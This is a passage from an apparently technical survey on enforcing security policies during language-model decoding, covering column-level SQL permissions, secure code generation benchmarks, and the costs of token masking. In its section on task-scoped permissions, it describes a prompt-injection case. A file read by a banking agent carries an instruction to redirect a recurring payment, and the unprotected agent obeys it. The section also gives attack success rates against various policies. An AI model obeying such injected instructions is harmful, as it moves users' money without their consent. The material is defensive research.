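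The system can also return the errors to the model for one more attempt, still under the mask. This helps with ordinary mistakes too, such as requesting a column from a table that doesn't have it. Arjmandi measured the effect on accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,034 Spider questions:

| Method | Queries that run | Queries with the correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| Mask only | 91.3% | 53.7% |
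| Mask, final check and one retry | 94.5% | 55.2% |

The mask alone made little difference because a model of this size rarely makes syntax errors. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, constraints raised the share of correct results from 16% to 29% on 100 questions, but that model couldn't use the error messages.

### Column rules that a mask can enforce

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) presents PCC-SQL, a system that enforces column permissions during generation for a restricted part of SQL. PCC-SQL offers the model column names that include the table, such as `users.email`, so it can check the policy before the model writes the query's list of tables.

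The policy can also depend on how a query uses a column. For example, it may allow `avg(salary)` but not `salary` itself. A column's position in the query determines how it is used, so the checker can tell from the prefix which columns to allow. If no column is allowed, the checker ends the query with a refusal, which GRID's analyst grammar can't do.

None of the three models tested with PCC-SQL produced a query that broke the column policy on any of three benchmarks. On a version of Spider with these policies, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B broke them in 30.7% of cases when it only had the rules in its prompt, and in 0.4% when the system also let it retry up to three times. PCC-SQL returned a query that ran and obeyed the policy in 88.7% of cases, compared with about 50% for both of the other methods. That count includes queries that don't answer the question, such as one that returns an average salary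 when the user asked for individual salaries. On questions that the policy allowed the model to answer directly, PCC-SQL with the two smaller models gave correct results less often than the prompting methods, by 5 to 18 percentage points.

PCC-SQL doesn't support several common features of SQL, such as combining the results of two queries with `union`. Its guarantee also covers how queries use columns and not what someone can infer from the results. If the policy allows `name` in conditions and `salary` in averages, this query complies:

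```sql
select avg(employees.salary) from employees
where employees.name = 'Kim Lee';
```

If only one employee has that name, the average is that employee's salary. Policy D, which requires that outsiders learn nothing about a secret, would forbid this query, but a rule about how columns may be used permits it.

### Permissions for a single task

A role's permissions stay the same from one question to the next. The analyst may read every order, even when the current question is about a single customer. This becomes a problem when the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their results, because those results may contain an attacker's instructions. This attack, known as prompt injection, can succeed without exceeding the role's permissions.

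Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, restrict the agent to what its current task requires. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion models. At each round of refinement, the model predicts the whole output. CoDA finds the tool names and sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, in that prediction and suppresses tokens that don't lead to a permitted value. It can also reopen text the model has already written. For instance, if it replaces a forbidden tool with a permitted one, it has the model write new arguments to match.

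In one example, a user asked a banking agent to read a file about a change of address and update the account. The file also contained an instruction to redirect a recurring payment to another account. The unprotected agent did both, while the agent under CoDA updated only the address.

The policy for each task lists the permitted tools and the kinds of restriction that apply. It is set before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, so an injection can't change it. An attacker can at most steer the agent towards other actions that the policy permits.

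### Who writes the policy

Cardei and colleagues compared policies from two sources. People produced the ideal, or "oracle", policies by revising a language model's draft over several rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 wrote the automatic policies in a single attempt, from the user's request and descriptions of the tools and available restrictions. Neither process took the injected instructions into account.

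The researchers then attacked agents in four simulated settings, making up to 100 attempts per scenario to find an injection that worked. The table gives the results for DiffusionGemma, the stronger of their two main models. Ranges span the results for the three policy writers.

| Setting | Successful attacks: no policy | Ideal | Automatic | Tasks completed under attack: no policy | Ideal | Automatic |
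|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 48.1–51.9% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 45.8–54.2% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 60.0–65.7% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% | 50.7–54.9% |

With LLaDA-2 Mini, a weaker model, ideal policies again stopped every attack. Automatic policies let through 8.3–13.9% of attacks on Banking, and those from two of the three policy writers let through 3.7% on Slack.

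Applying the policy throughout generation helped CoDA complete more tasks. When the researchers applied the same ideal policies to DiffusionGemma only at the last step, nearly all attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 35.5% on Slack and from 44.4% to zero on Banking. The last-step method forces changes on a finished text, so this comparison doesn't show how well rejecting the text and trying again would have worked.

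Enforcement was the same for both kinds of policy, so the successful attacks on Banking suggest a weakness in the policies. The ideal policies were safer there, but the agent completed fewer tasks under them. Strictly enforcing a loose policy can also protect less well than relying on a language model's judgement, which guarantees nothing. A prompt-based guardrail that relies on such judgement let through 6.3% of attacks on Banking, fewer than CoDA did with any of the automatic policies.

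A design choice in CoDA may explain some of the difference. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number is in a file. The request doesn't name the recipient, so CoDA has no permitted value to enforce. In Travel and Workspace, CoDA withholds an action until it has a permitted value for each protected argument. In Banking and Slack, it leaves an argument unrestricted if it has no permitted value, and attacks got past the automatic policies only in these two settings. A policy can close this gap by removing the payment tool, but then the agent can't pay the bill.

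GRID's guarantee depends on its policy in the same way. If an administrator puts `salaries` on the analyst's list by mistake, the mask will let the model write it. But an administrator can write a role once and have others review it before anyone uses it. A policy for a single task has to be ready each time a user makes a request, which leaves little time for several rounds of human revision. So Cardei and colleagues treat their ideal policies as an upper bound rather than a method a real system could use.

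## Does checking during generation make code less vulnerable?

Nobody can list every way to write vulnerable code the way a database administrator can list the tables an analyst may read. A constraint against vulnerabilities therefore has to be a simpler textual rule that correlates with safety, and only measurement can show whether it makes programs safer. Fu and colleagues ran the first substantial test of this in 2024. Their results are dated because the models they used are far weaker than current ones. Their scoring method has held up better, since it exposed a serious flaw in how earlier work had measured security.

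### Scoring security and function together

Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 programming prompts covering 34 types of vulnerability from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. Each prompt sets a task in which a particular mistake is easy to make, such as building a database command from a visitor's input. Every prompt has unit tests, which run the generated code and check that its results are correct. To judge security, Fu and colleagues used the static analysers CodeQL and Sonar.

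Their main metric, secure-pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* generated programs passes both the unit tests and the security checks. If a model has written *n* programs for a prompt and *s* of them pass both, the estimate for that prompt is

secure-pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked from the *n* all fail. With ten programs, four of them good, secure-pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 67%. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *s*/*n*, here 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all prompts.

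Fu and colleagues applied this metric to SVEN, a method He and Vechev published in 2023. SVEN uses prefix tuning, which trains a short series of numerical vectors and feeds them to the model ahead of its input. This "prefix" is unrelated to the prefix of an unfinished program. The vectors make secure code more probable without changing the model itself. According to *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), He and Vechev reported that SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% on CodeGen-2.7B, a small code model.

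On CodeGuard+, SVEN scored 71.91% when Fu and colleagues counted only security, but 29.14% on secure-pass@1, which also requires the code to work correctly. A program that never touches the database can't contain an SQL injection, so a model can do well on a security-only score by leaving out the risky part of the task. Part of the gap arises because a model as small as CodeGen writes many faulty programs even without SVEN, and the security-only score doesn't count those failures either.

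With constrained decoding and no security training, CodeGen reached a secure-pass@1 of 51.25%, against 36.3% for SVEN. Fu and colleagues tested SVEN with two procedures for choosing tokens, and switching between them changed its score by seven points, nearly half the gap between SVEN and constrained decoding.

### What the constraints enforced

For each prompt, Fu and colleagues wrote the constraints by hand as required or banned key phrases. They applied these constraints with constrained beam sampling, described earlier, which works on several candidate texts at once.

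Suppose a prompt asks for a C function that returns element `i` of an array with ten elements, and the required phrase is `if (i >= 0 && i < 10)`. The model's most probable next line might be `return a[i];`, with no check. The procedure also extends some candidates with the required phrase, one token at a time. After the phrase is complete, the model writes the rest as it likes. It could write this:

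```c
int get(int *a, int i) {
    if (i >= 0 && i < 10) {
        count_access(i);
    }
    return a[i];
}
```

The function contains the required phrase but still reads outside the array when `i` is 12, because the check protects the wrong line. The phrase rule is therefore not a sound test for this vulnerability. It isn't permissive either, because it forbids a safe function that begins with `if (i < 0 || i > 9) return -1;`. The procedure enforces only wording that makes a safe program more likely.

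Whoever wrote the phrases knew which weakness each prompt was meant to provoke and how programmers usually prevent it. SVEN had no such information about individual prompts. Part of the difference between 51.25% and 36.3% may therefore come from the phrases acting as hints, which a developer could also have put in the prompt. Giving SVEN the same hints could show how large that part is.

In ordinary use, a developer asks for a feature and nobody has written key phrases for it. Sivapiran lists having to specify constraints by hand for each type of vulnerability as a limitation of the method. It may be possible to automate the first half of this work, identifying the weakness that code for a task is likely to have. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tried this on the 119 tasks of CWEval, a newer benchmark. When they searched the CWE catalogue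 with the task description, the right weakness was among the top five results for 47.1% of tasks. They then had a language model write a plausible vulnerable solution first, searched with that as well, and had a model rank the results, which raised the figure to 89.1%. But a catalogue entry describes a weakness in prose, and someone would still have to turn it into a constraint that fits the program.

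### Regenerating until the constraints hold

Constrained beam sampling does not always produce output with all the required phrases, so Fu and colleagues generated outputs for each prompt until ten satisfied the constraints or they had generated 100.

This makes the comparison with SVEN harder to interpret, because throwing away outputs can raise a score even if nothing constrains the decoding. Imagine that an unconstrained model writes 100 programs for a prompt (the figures are invented):

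| | Programs | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the required phrase | 40 | 20 |
| Do not contain it | 60 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 30 |

The model scores 30% over all its programs and 50% when a filter keeps only those with the phrase. This filter checks finished code, so anyone could also apply it to the outputs of SVEN or of a model behind a commercial interface. The 51.25% therefore measures the combined effect of constrained decoding and filtering. Finding out what the decoding adds would require applying the same filter to both methods and giving them the same number of attempts.

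The constraints may still have had an effect. If a model almost never writes a bounds check on its own, filtering would need a huge number of attempts, while constrained beam sampling builds the check directly into some of its candidates. The experiment is good evidence that the right phrase helps a small model, but weaker evidence that constrained decoding is the better way to supply it.

### Can the security scores be trusted?

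Two years later, in *Position*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reviewed five methods for generating secure code: SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec, CodeGuard+ and HexaCoder. They did not rerun the original experiments, but they added two small examples of their own. They acknowledge that most of their claims about robustness are hypotheses.

In one example, SVEN wrote a function that takes a token from a web request and unpacks it with a Python routine that can run code hidden in its input. An attacker could use the function to run any program on the server. CodeQL found nothing wrong because it lost track of the data inside an error-handling block. Bandit, another scanner, flagged the function, and so did GPT-4o. Tessa and colleagues also cite measurements in which Bandit and a scanner called Bearer gave scores 25% lower than CodeQL's.

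SVEN's true score could be higher or lower than 29.14%. Adding more scanners would lower the score further, so Tessa and colleagues conclude that 29.14% is an upper bound. But a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, because scanners also raise false alarms, as they point out, and each false alarm counts a safe program as vulnerable.

Their second example is SafeCoder, which trains a model on secure and insecure programs. When they reworded a prompt as a student might ask it, SafeCoder's security score fell from 89.0% to 86.3%. They call this minor sensitivity, which seems right for a 2.7-point drop on a single weakness.

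The scores also aren't comparable across studies, because each study used different tests. The SVEN paper used 60 scenarios of its own and scanned the code with CodeQL, the PromSec paper used private datasets and other scanners, and Fu and colleagues used 91 prompts and two scanners.

Tessa and colleagues also say that token-level decoding can't verify semantic properties, which depend on what code does rather than how it looks. This is a fair criticism of key phrases, but it is too broad as a general claim. The properties a decoder can verify depend on the checker it uses, and the TypeScript type checker described earlier tracks which operations each value allows during decoding.

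### Steering and revising without a hard rule

Other researchers use a trained model instead of hand-written constraints to assess security during generation. *CoSec* requires training a small second model on secure code, then uses its output to adjust the main model's token probabilities at each step. Sivapiran reports that this raised the average share of secure programs by 5.02% to 37.14% across six models. CoSec makes insecure tokens less likely but doesn't forbid them, so it can't guarantee secure code.

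There is some reason to expect a model to do part of this work itself. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that language models can find vulnerabilities in code that they have just written, and that asking for secure code in the prompt helps only sometimes. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, try to bring this ability into the first draft. Their system, Stream of Revision, teaches a model to stop and repair its own code:

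1. While writing, the model can produce a special token that announces a revision.
2. It then copies out the passage it wants to change. A mask allows only tokens that keep the copy identical to some stretch of the code written so far.
3. It writes a replacement.
4. A separate program swaps the old passage for the new one in the user's copy, and the model carries on.

The method only appends to the model's context, so it works with ordinary left-to-right models. The only hard constraint is the mask, which ensures that each copied passage appears in the code. Without the mask, about 10% of the copied passages appeared nowhere in the code. But nothing forces the model to detect a vulnerability or replace it with safe code.

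Yang and colleagues trained models on about 1,000 real security fixes in C and C++. They tested them on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, with these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Secure programs in C | Secure programs in C++ | Tokens read per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.36% | 76.03% | 113 | 205 |
| Training on the corrected functions alone | 66.48% | 78.17% | 113 | 207 |
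| Finding and repairing flaws after generation | 70.87% | 82.23% | 743 | 481 |
| Stream of Revision | 73.76% | 83.47% | 113 | 220 |

The control model in the second row saw the same corrected functions but never learned to revise. It improved much less, so the revising itself seems to matter. The third row is one of the few direct comparisons between repair during generation and repair afterwards. Stream of Revision did slightly better on security than the repair agent and used less than half as many output tokens. But Yang and colleagues built that agent themselves, and a more thorough one might do better.

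SafeCoder, which never revises anything, did almost as well on this model, averaging 78.20% on C and C++ compared with 78.62%. Qwen2.5-7B improved in all four languages outside the training data, but CodeLlama-7B fell from 76.10% to 72.68% in Java and got slightly worse in JavaScript.

The experiment also has the problem that CodeGuard+ was designed to solve, because static checkers scored security on one set of tasks and unit tests scored function on another, HumanEval. Qwen2.5-7B revised its code in 322 of 1,681 security tasks but only once in HumanEval. The HumanEval score therefore shows that the training did no general harm, but it shows almost nothing about whether revised programs still work. Yang and colleagues did check whether revised programs still parsed, and only four of the 322 parsed before revision but not after. They also read 40 revisions and saw no obvious damage. A third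 of those revisions only tidied the code and were unrelated to security.

### Feedback from tests on finished code

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on finished programs in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. Their system, SecTDD, runs a program against functional and security tests and returns the failures to the model for up to two revisions. They judged the final program by running it on hidden tests, which the model never received and which cover different behaviour from the visible ones. For instance, if a visible test attacks a program with one kind of separator between commands, a hidden test might use another.

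The methods with feedback all started from the same first drafts, so a difference in outcome had to come from the repair. There were 465 drafts in the main comparison, from four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Liang and colleagues compared two ways of reporting failures:

| Feedback to the model | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|
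| At most two failures, security first, with a short explanation | 80 | 0 |
| All failures, as raw logs | 83 | 3 |

A program counts as repaired if it failed the hidden tests before the feedback and passed all of them afterwards, for both security and function. With either kind of feedback, the models ended up with 80 more programs that passed, or about 17% of the drafts. How the system phrased the failures made hardly any difference.

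Liang and colleagues also tried showing the model all the visible tests before it wrote any code. This raised the share of secure and correct programs by an average of 19.3 percentage points. It helped in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and hurt in the other two, one of which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks from CodeGuard+. Feedback also helped little on those tasks. Only 21 of 110 first drafts failed a visible test, and feedback repaired four of them. Some of the other drafts passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, so the system had no failure to report.

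Tests on finished code therefore have a weakness similar to that of key phrases, because someone has to anticipate the attack. But tests have the advantage of checking what the program does, so code with a bounds check in the wrong place would fail.

Liang and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their comparison because they couldn't apply it uniformly to models they ran themselves and models they could reach only through an API. The same obstacle explains why the evidence on constrained decoding for security doesn't cover the newest models. Al Mamun and Uddin did test a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using a method that needs only the model's text output.

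The SecGent system gives the model the five CWE entries that seem most relevant to the task. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test before the model writes any code. SecGent then runs the program, sends failures back to the model, and accepts a repair only if it improves one of the two results without worsening the other.

One CWEval task shows why the benchmark needs both tests. The model has to write a JavaScript function that stores a user's value in a web header. An attacker can add headers of their own by putting a line break in the value. When asked directly, Qwen3-Coder-30B left out the check for line breaks in all five attempts. With the CWE entries in the prompt, four of five attempts rejected a valid list of languages because they accepted only a single language code. Under SecGent, four of five attempts blocked line breaks and accepted everything else.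 A decoder that required a check for line breaks would have prevented the original mistake, but not the needless restriction.

When SecGent used Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1% of its programs were both secure and correct on CWEval's own tests. SecGent never used those tests for repairs. Its result was 4.8% better than that of AutoGen, the strongest of the four alternatives, and 6.2% better than that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on the same model with instructions to write secure code, so those two must have scored between 86% and 88%. Repair after failed tests added at most 6.7% for any model, mostly by restoring functionality.

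With good instructions, a strong model thus leaves far fewer failures for further techniques to fix than CodeGen did in 2024, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare exactly. Smaller models still leave many failures. Across the four open models that Al Mamun and Uddin tested, 29.2% of working programs failed the security tests when the models had no help.

### The case for hard constraints

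Test feedback improves the average program, but Livshits argues that improving the average is the wrong goal. Many current systems combine a generator that writes code, a checker that looks for flaws and an automated attacker that tries to exploit them, often using a language model for all three. According to Livshits, the vulnerabilities that matter most are rare and appear only after a long chain of conditions, such as an error during an unusual request under heavy load. A defender with a limited budget has to search the whole program and will miss most of these vulnerabilities, while a real attacker can concentrate on one for as long as it takes.

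The defender's automated attacker also has to avoid damaging the system it is testing, a constraint that criminals don't have. Code that withstands attacks by today's models may be broken by next year's, or by a private model that the defender can't use. Livshits calls this weak forward security.

Livshits considers formal verification as an alternative and concludes that it requires too much of developers. In one system, Astrogator, the user confirms a precise description of what the program should do, and software then checks the program against it. In a test with 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct ones. A developer would have to review the other 17%, and Livshits doubts that people used to clicking "accept all" would do so properly.

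The proposal would build hard rules into the generator, such as requiring a bounds check on every array access and sanitising every string before it appears on a web page. These rules would be much stronger than the key phrases of Fu and colleagues, because a required phrase can appear anywhere in the program, whereas these rules apply to each array access and each string. They would also remain effective against better attackers, since a working bounds check doesn't stop working when models improve. But they protect only against the weaknesses they describe, so a program with perfect bounds checks can still let any visitor delete another visitor's account.

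Livshits offers arguments but no experiments, and other people's results support some parts of the case better than others. The best support for hard rules comes from languages such as Rust, whose compiler already enforces memory safety. For injection attacks and most other web weaknesses, the closest test is still CodeGuard+, which uses phrases written for individual prompts.

The claim that most security fixes are small and local is based on PatchDB, a collection of security patches. Training data from Yang and colleagues suggests that the claim is less general. They extracted 1,022 examples from fixes that changed a single passage in a single function, and 3,439 from fixes that were more spread out. These counts overstate the share of large fixes, because one fix that touches ten functions can supply ten examples, but they still show that large fixes are common enough to matter. Even when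 a fix is one line long, finding the right line may take knowledge of the whole program, because a function's safety can depend on its callers.

The preference for diffusion models has the least evidence. Livshits cites their speed and their access to the whole draft. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues described earlier, the method that revised whole texts produced far fewer working programs than the left-to-right one, though the revision method was not a modern diffusion model. CoDA has since enforced permissions on diffusion models, but for an agent's tool calls, not for vulnerabilities in code. Yang and colleagues expect diffusion models to need more computation than revision in a left-to-right model, because they process the full text again in every round. An experiment could settle this by giving both kinds of model the same hard rule and comparing how many secure and correct programs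 each produces and how much computing time each needs.

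## What does rejecting tokens cost?

When a checker rejects a token, the decoding procedure redistributes that token's probability among the remaining tokens. Every output is still a permitted program, but some permitted programs become far more likely than they should be.

Suppose a model has to write a Python program that compresses a folder, and the policy bans `os.system`, a function that runs operating system commands. The model begins with `import os` with a probability of 0.9, and with `import shutil`, a library that can compress folders itself, with a probability of 0.1. Of the programs it would write after `import os`, 99% call the banned function. None of those after `import shutil` do. (These figures are invented.)

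| First line | Model's probability | Permitted | Product | Share of permitted programs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import os` | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| `import shutil` | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 91.7% | 10% |

Generating whole programs and discarding the forbidden ones would leave a set in which about 8% begin with `import os`. Under masking, 90% of outputs still begin that way, because both first lines can lead to a permitted program. The mask acts only when the model is about to write `os.system`, and it then forces a continuation that would otherwise have a 1% probability.

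Masking tokens can weaken a security policy. Suppose the policy's author forgot to ban `os.popen`, which also runs operating system commands, and all the permitted programs that begin with `import os` use it. Throwing away forbidden programs would leave `os.popen` in 8% of outputs, but masking would put it in 90%.

### The exact probabilities

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out what the probabilities should be. Let *P*(*t* | *s*) be the model's probability for token *t* after prefix *s*. Let *c*(*st*) be the chance that the model, continuing freely after *s* and *t*, ends up with a permitted program. The correct probability of *t* is then

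*Q*(*t* | *s*) = *P*(*t* | *s*) · *c*(*st*) / Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *s*) · *c*(*su*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. Masking uses the same formula but replaces *c* with 1 if a permitted completion exists and with 0 if none does. In the example, *c* is 0.01 after `import os`, so masking overstates it by a factor of 100.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for whole texts. If α is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step, masking divides the probability of each permitted token by α. The probability of a finished text is therefore its original probability divided by the product of the α's from every step. This raises a program's probability by a larger factor when the mask removed more probability at the steps leading to it.

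Park and colleagues demonstrated this with a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints but only 30% of the time with the mask. Once it had begun with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, which is impractical for a real model. Throwing away forbidden programs and trying again gives the correct distribution without computing *c*. In the example, 10.9% of programs pass, so this takes about nine attempts on average. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no guarantee on how many attempts a constraint will need.

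### Estimating what comes later

Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, learns from earlier outputs. The first output is the same as under masking, but the algorithm records how much probability the mask removes at each step and lowers its estimate of *c* for the prefixes on that path. If the first output begins with `import os` and the mask then removes 99% of the probability in one step, the estimate for that prefix falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next output has only an 8% chance of beginning with `import os`. In real code, the forbidden continuations are spread over many paths, and each output reveals only some of them.

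ASAp is therefore slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, and for some problems the distribution had barely improved after all 2,000. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's outputs were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 of its outputs were correct, compared with 363 under masking.

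Another approach runs several partial programs side by side. Suppose nine out of ten begin with `import os` and the tenth begins with `import shutil`. When the mask removes 99% of the probability from the nine, each gets a weight of 0.01, while the tenth keeps a weight of 1. The procedure then draws ten new partial programs from the old ones in proportion to their weights. About 92% of the draws give `import shutil`, which is the correct share. This works only if at least one partial program began with `import shutil`. If each of ten independent starts has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 35% chance that none does.

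Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, estimate *c* in advance so that they need fewer partial programs. They train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, then calculate the simpler model's chance of reaching a permitted ending. In tests on function calls, sentences with required keywords, and SQL, their method approached the correct distribution with significantly fewer partial texts. It covers only constraints that a finite automaton can express, so it can't enforce bracket matching at unlimited nesting depth.

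In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a correction once for each grammar. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints and note which ones are valid. They use these results to train a small statistical model that estimates *c* from the proposed token and the state of the parser. During decoding, they multiply the masked probabilities by this estimate. The mask stays in place, so a bad estimate can't let forbidden text through.

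The simpler of Özgü and colleagues' two full versions came closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of 14 grammars for formulas and on three of four SQL queries. The SQL exception was the only query that combined two tables. They measured closeness to the model's own distribution, not whether the outputs solved the task. The training needs some valid texts, so the method is unlikely to help with a policy that the model almost never follows by itself.

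### Writing a draft first

A strict output format can also lower a model's accuracy. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 when the output must have the form `{"answer": "..."}`. Without constraints, the model would probably begin with a word such as "Ok", so the opening bracket has a very low probability. With the mask enforcing the format, the model answered 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

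One remedy is draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft without constraints, then writes the final answer under the mask with the draft added to its input. The draft makes the required format and the correct answer more probable, so the mask removes less probability.

Across six models and four sets of problems, this raised the average share of correct and well-formed answers from 32.9% to 43.5%. A model with one billion parameters improved from 15.24% to 39.04% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the harder problems of MATH500, Reddy and colleagues also measured accuracy when the prompt described the format but no mask enforced it:

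| Model size | Format in the prompt only | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 14 billion | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The first column counts correct answers even if their format was wrong. The draft recovered nearly all of the loss for the smallest model, about a third for the 7-billion-parameter model, and just under half for the largest.

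Some of this gain may come from the room a draft gives the model for working, rather than from less distorted probabilities. The format in the equation example has no such room, and adding a field for working might help as much as a draft. The tests covered maths, logic and summaries, but not code. The benefit for code could be smaller, because a model can already work in steps there using comments and intermediate variables. The draft may also contain forbidden code, so a system that uses this method has to make sure that nothing runs it.

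### Checkers that reject too much

Even perfectly corrected probabilities don't help if the checker rejects good programs. *Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026), a student research abstract at the programming languages conference PLDI, argues that a checker should let no invalid program through. But it also reports that overly strict checkers can make a model significantly worse at following instructions and writing code that works.

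Cesario attributes this to a mismatch between the language the model has learned and the smaller one the checker accepts. Such a mismatch can arise with Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript checker, which bans using a function before declaring it. A model that has learned to put helper functions at the bottom of a file will begin to call one, and the checker will block the name. The model then has to do without the helper or write its code inline, which it may do less well.

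The proposed remedy is to reduce the variability the model has to handle, through the training data, the programming language's design, or the model's architecture. For instance, one could rewrite the programs in the training data so that every function is defined before it is first used. The model would then rarely write code that the checker rejects. The abstract gives no figures for the harm or for these remedies. Two smaller models gave fewer correct answers under PCC-SQL, which supports only part of SQL, and this may be an example of the same problem.

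A system can also limit the damage without retraining if an exact check of finished code exists. It first generates code without constraints, then applies the strict prefix checker only if that attempt fails the check, as Mündler and colleagues did with their type checker.

A mask that permits only code also prevents the model from refusing a request in words, so the permitted outputs must include some form of refusal.

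### Rejection without a reason

The basic decoding loop rejects tokens without giving the model a reason. In the Rust example, the checker blocks the full stop after `let prio = tag`, but the mistake is two lines further up, where `tag` became a view into the message, and the decoder can't go back to change it. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues point out that the only way to continue is an unnatural one, making `tag` the start of a longer name that the program defines only later. The model has no information that would lead it to do this, and the resulting program may not do what the user asked.

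Backtracking lets the decoder delete text and try again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) shows that several methods differ only in how far they go back after an error. Ordinary masking goes back to just before the rejected token, and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's own method goes back a variable distance, most often to a recent token where the model was uncertain. Going back further brings the outputs closer to the correct distribution but takes more time.

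In the Rust example, the decoder has to return to the second line to repair the mistake. If it goes back only to the third, the view still exists and the same conflict can recur. Even if it goes back far enough, the model has no information about what was wrong, so it may write the same line again and might find a valid version only by chance.

A compiler error message supplies the missing reason, and in this example it points to the fix, which is to make `tag` a separate copy. But a model may repeat its mistake even with this feedback, as Qwen 3.5 9B often did, so the system can guarantee compliance only if it also refuses to release a program that fails the final check.

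For JSON, feedback on finished output has worked better than masking. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* compared the two on 9,558 real schemas, which specify the fields and values a JSON text must contain. Returning validation errors to the model covered 95% of the schemas, while popular constrained decoders covered as few as 50%. Feedback typically took another one to three seconds per schema. The decoders had trouble with schema rules that a context-free grammar can't express and with tokens that cross the boundaries of JSON's own units. The paper notes that models may be unusually good at JSON Schema because they saw so much of it in training. They would not have this advantage with a company's own security policy.

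### Time per token

Checking each token against a grammar now takes very little time. Arjmandi reports that GRID, the system that builds database permissions into a grammar, needs a median of 3.6 to 6.7 microseconds to produce a mask. With 32 concurrent requests on an Nvidia H100 processor, it increased the time per output token by 1.51%. The checking time doesn't grow as the text gets longer, at least up to 16,000 tokens, because GRID stores masks by the state of the parser rather than by the whole text. In a 2023 system that Arjmandi measured, the extra time per token grew by about 1.19 milliseconds with every position, so at that rate the thousandth token alone would take more than a second to check.

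A grammar takes longer to enforce when the system has not seen it before. When a request with a new database schema arrived, GRID took about 0.66 seconds to prepare the masks, and other requests in the same batch slowed down by about 34% during that time. GRID's developer made these measurements. The competing system llguidance was slower than GRID on typical tokens, but its times were more consistent in the slowest 1% of cases.

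Correcting the distribution can cost much more than masking. Özgü and colleagues measured the average time for a complete output from a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Formulas | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3.40 s | 5.16 s |
| Masking with SynCode | 2.97 s | 3.86 s |
| Masking with a learned correction | 2.52 s | 4.78 s |
| ASAp | 16.62 s | 80.44 s |

The learned correction, the simpler version described above, was faster than masking on formulas. It avoided some of the long outputs that masking can force, which saved more time than its extra work at each step took. For SQL, the researchers had to simplify the grammar before ASAp would finish.

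All these times are for enforcing grammars. Each check takes more work with type rules or a compiler, so GRID's figures don't measure how long it would take to enforce a richer security policy.

### Who can apply a mask

Masking requires the model's next-token probabilities and control over which token comes next, which many commercial services don't fully provide. A partial list of probabilities is not enough because it may omit the permitted tokens. In the equation example, a service that returned only the most probable tokens might list "Ok" and several other words but not the opening bracket.

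The provider has full access and can apply masks itself. Dang and colleagues note that constrained decoding is already widely used for proprietary models, including through OpenAI's API. A customer can ask for output that follows a JSON schema, and the provider's servers enforce it. A schema can require a field named `code` to contain text, but it can't require that text to be well-typed TypeScript or free of SQL injection. To enforce such a policy token by token, the provider would have to run the customer's own checker inside the decoding loop.

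A customer who can't mask a model's tokens has to use methods that need only the model's text, such as checking finished programs or using compiler feedback during generation. A customer who runs an open-weight model can apply any mask, but is limited to that model's abilities.

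## Can a code checker enforce a ban on harmful purposes?

Policy E says that a program must not be meant to harm anyone. The word "meant" can refer to at least three things, all of which people call intent:

- what the user wanted the program to do
- what the person who requested it will use it for
- what the model was aiming at when it wrote the code

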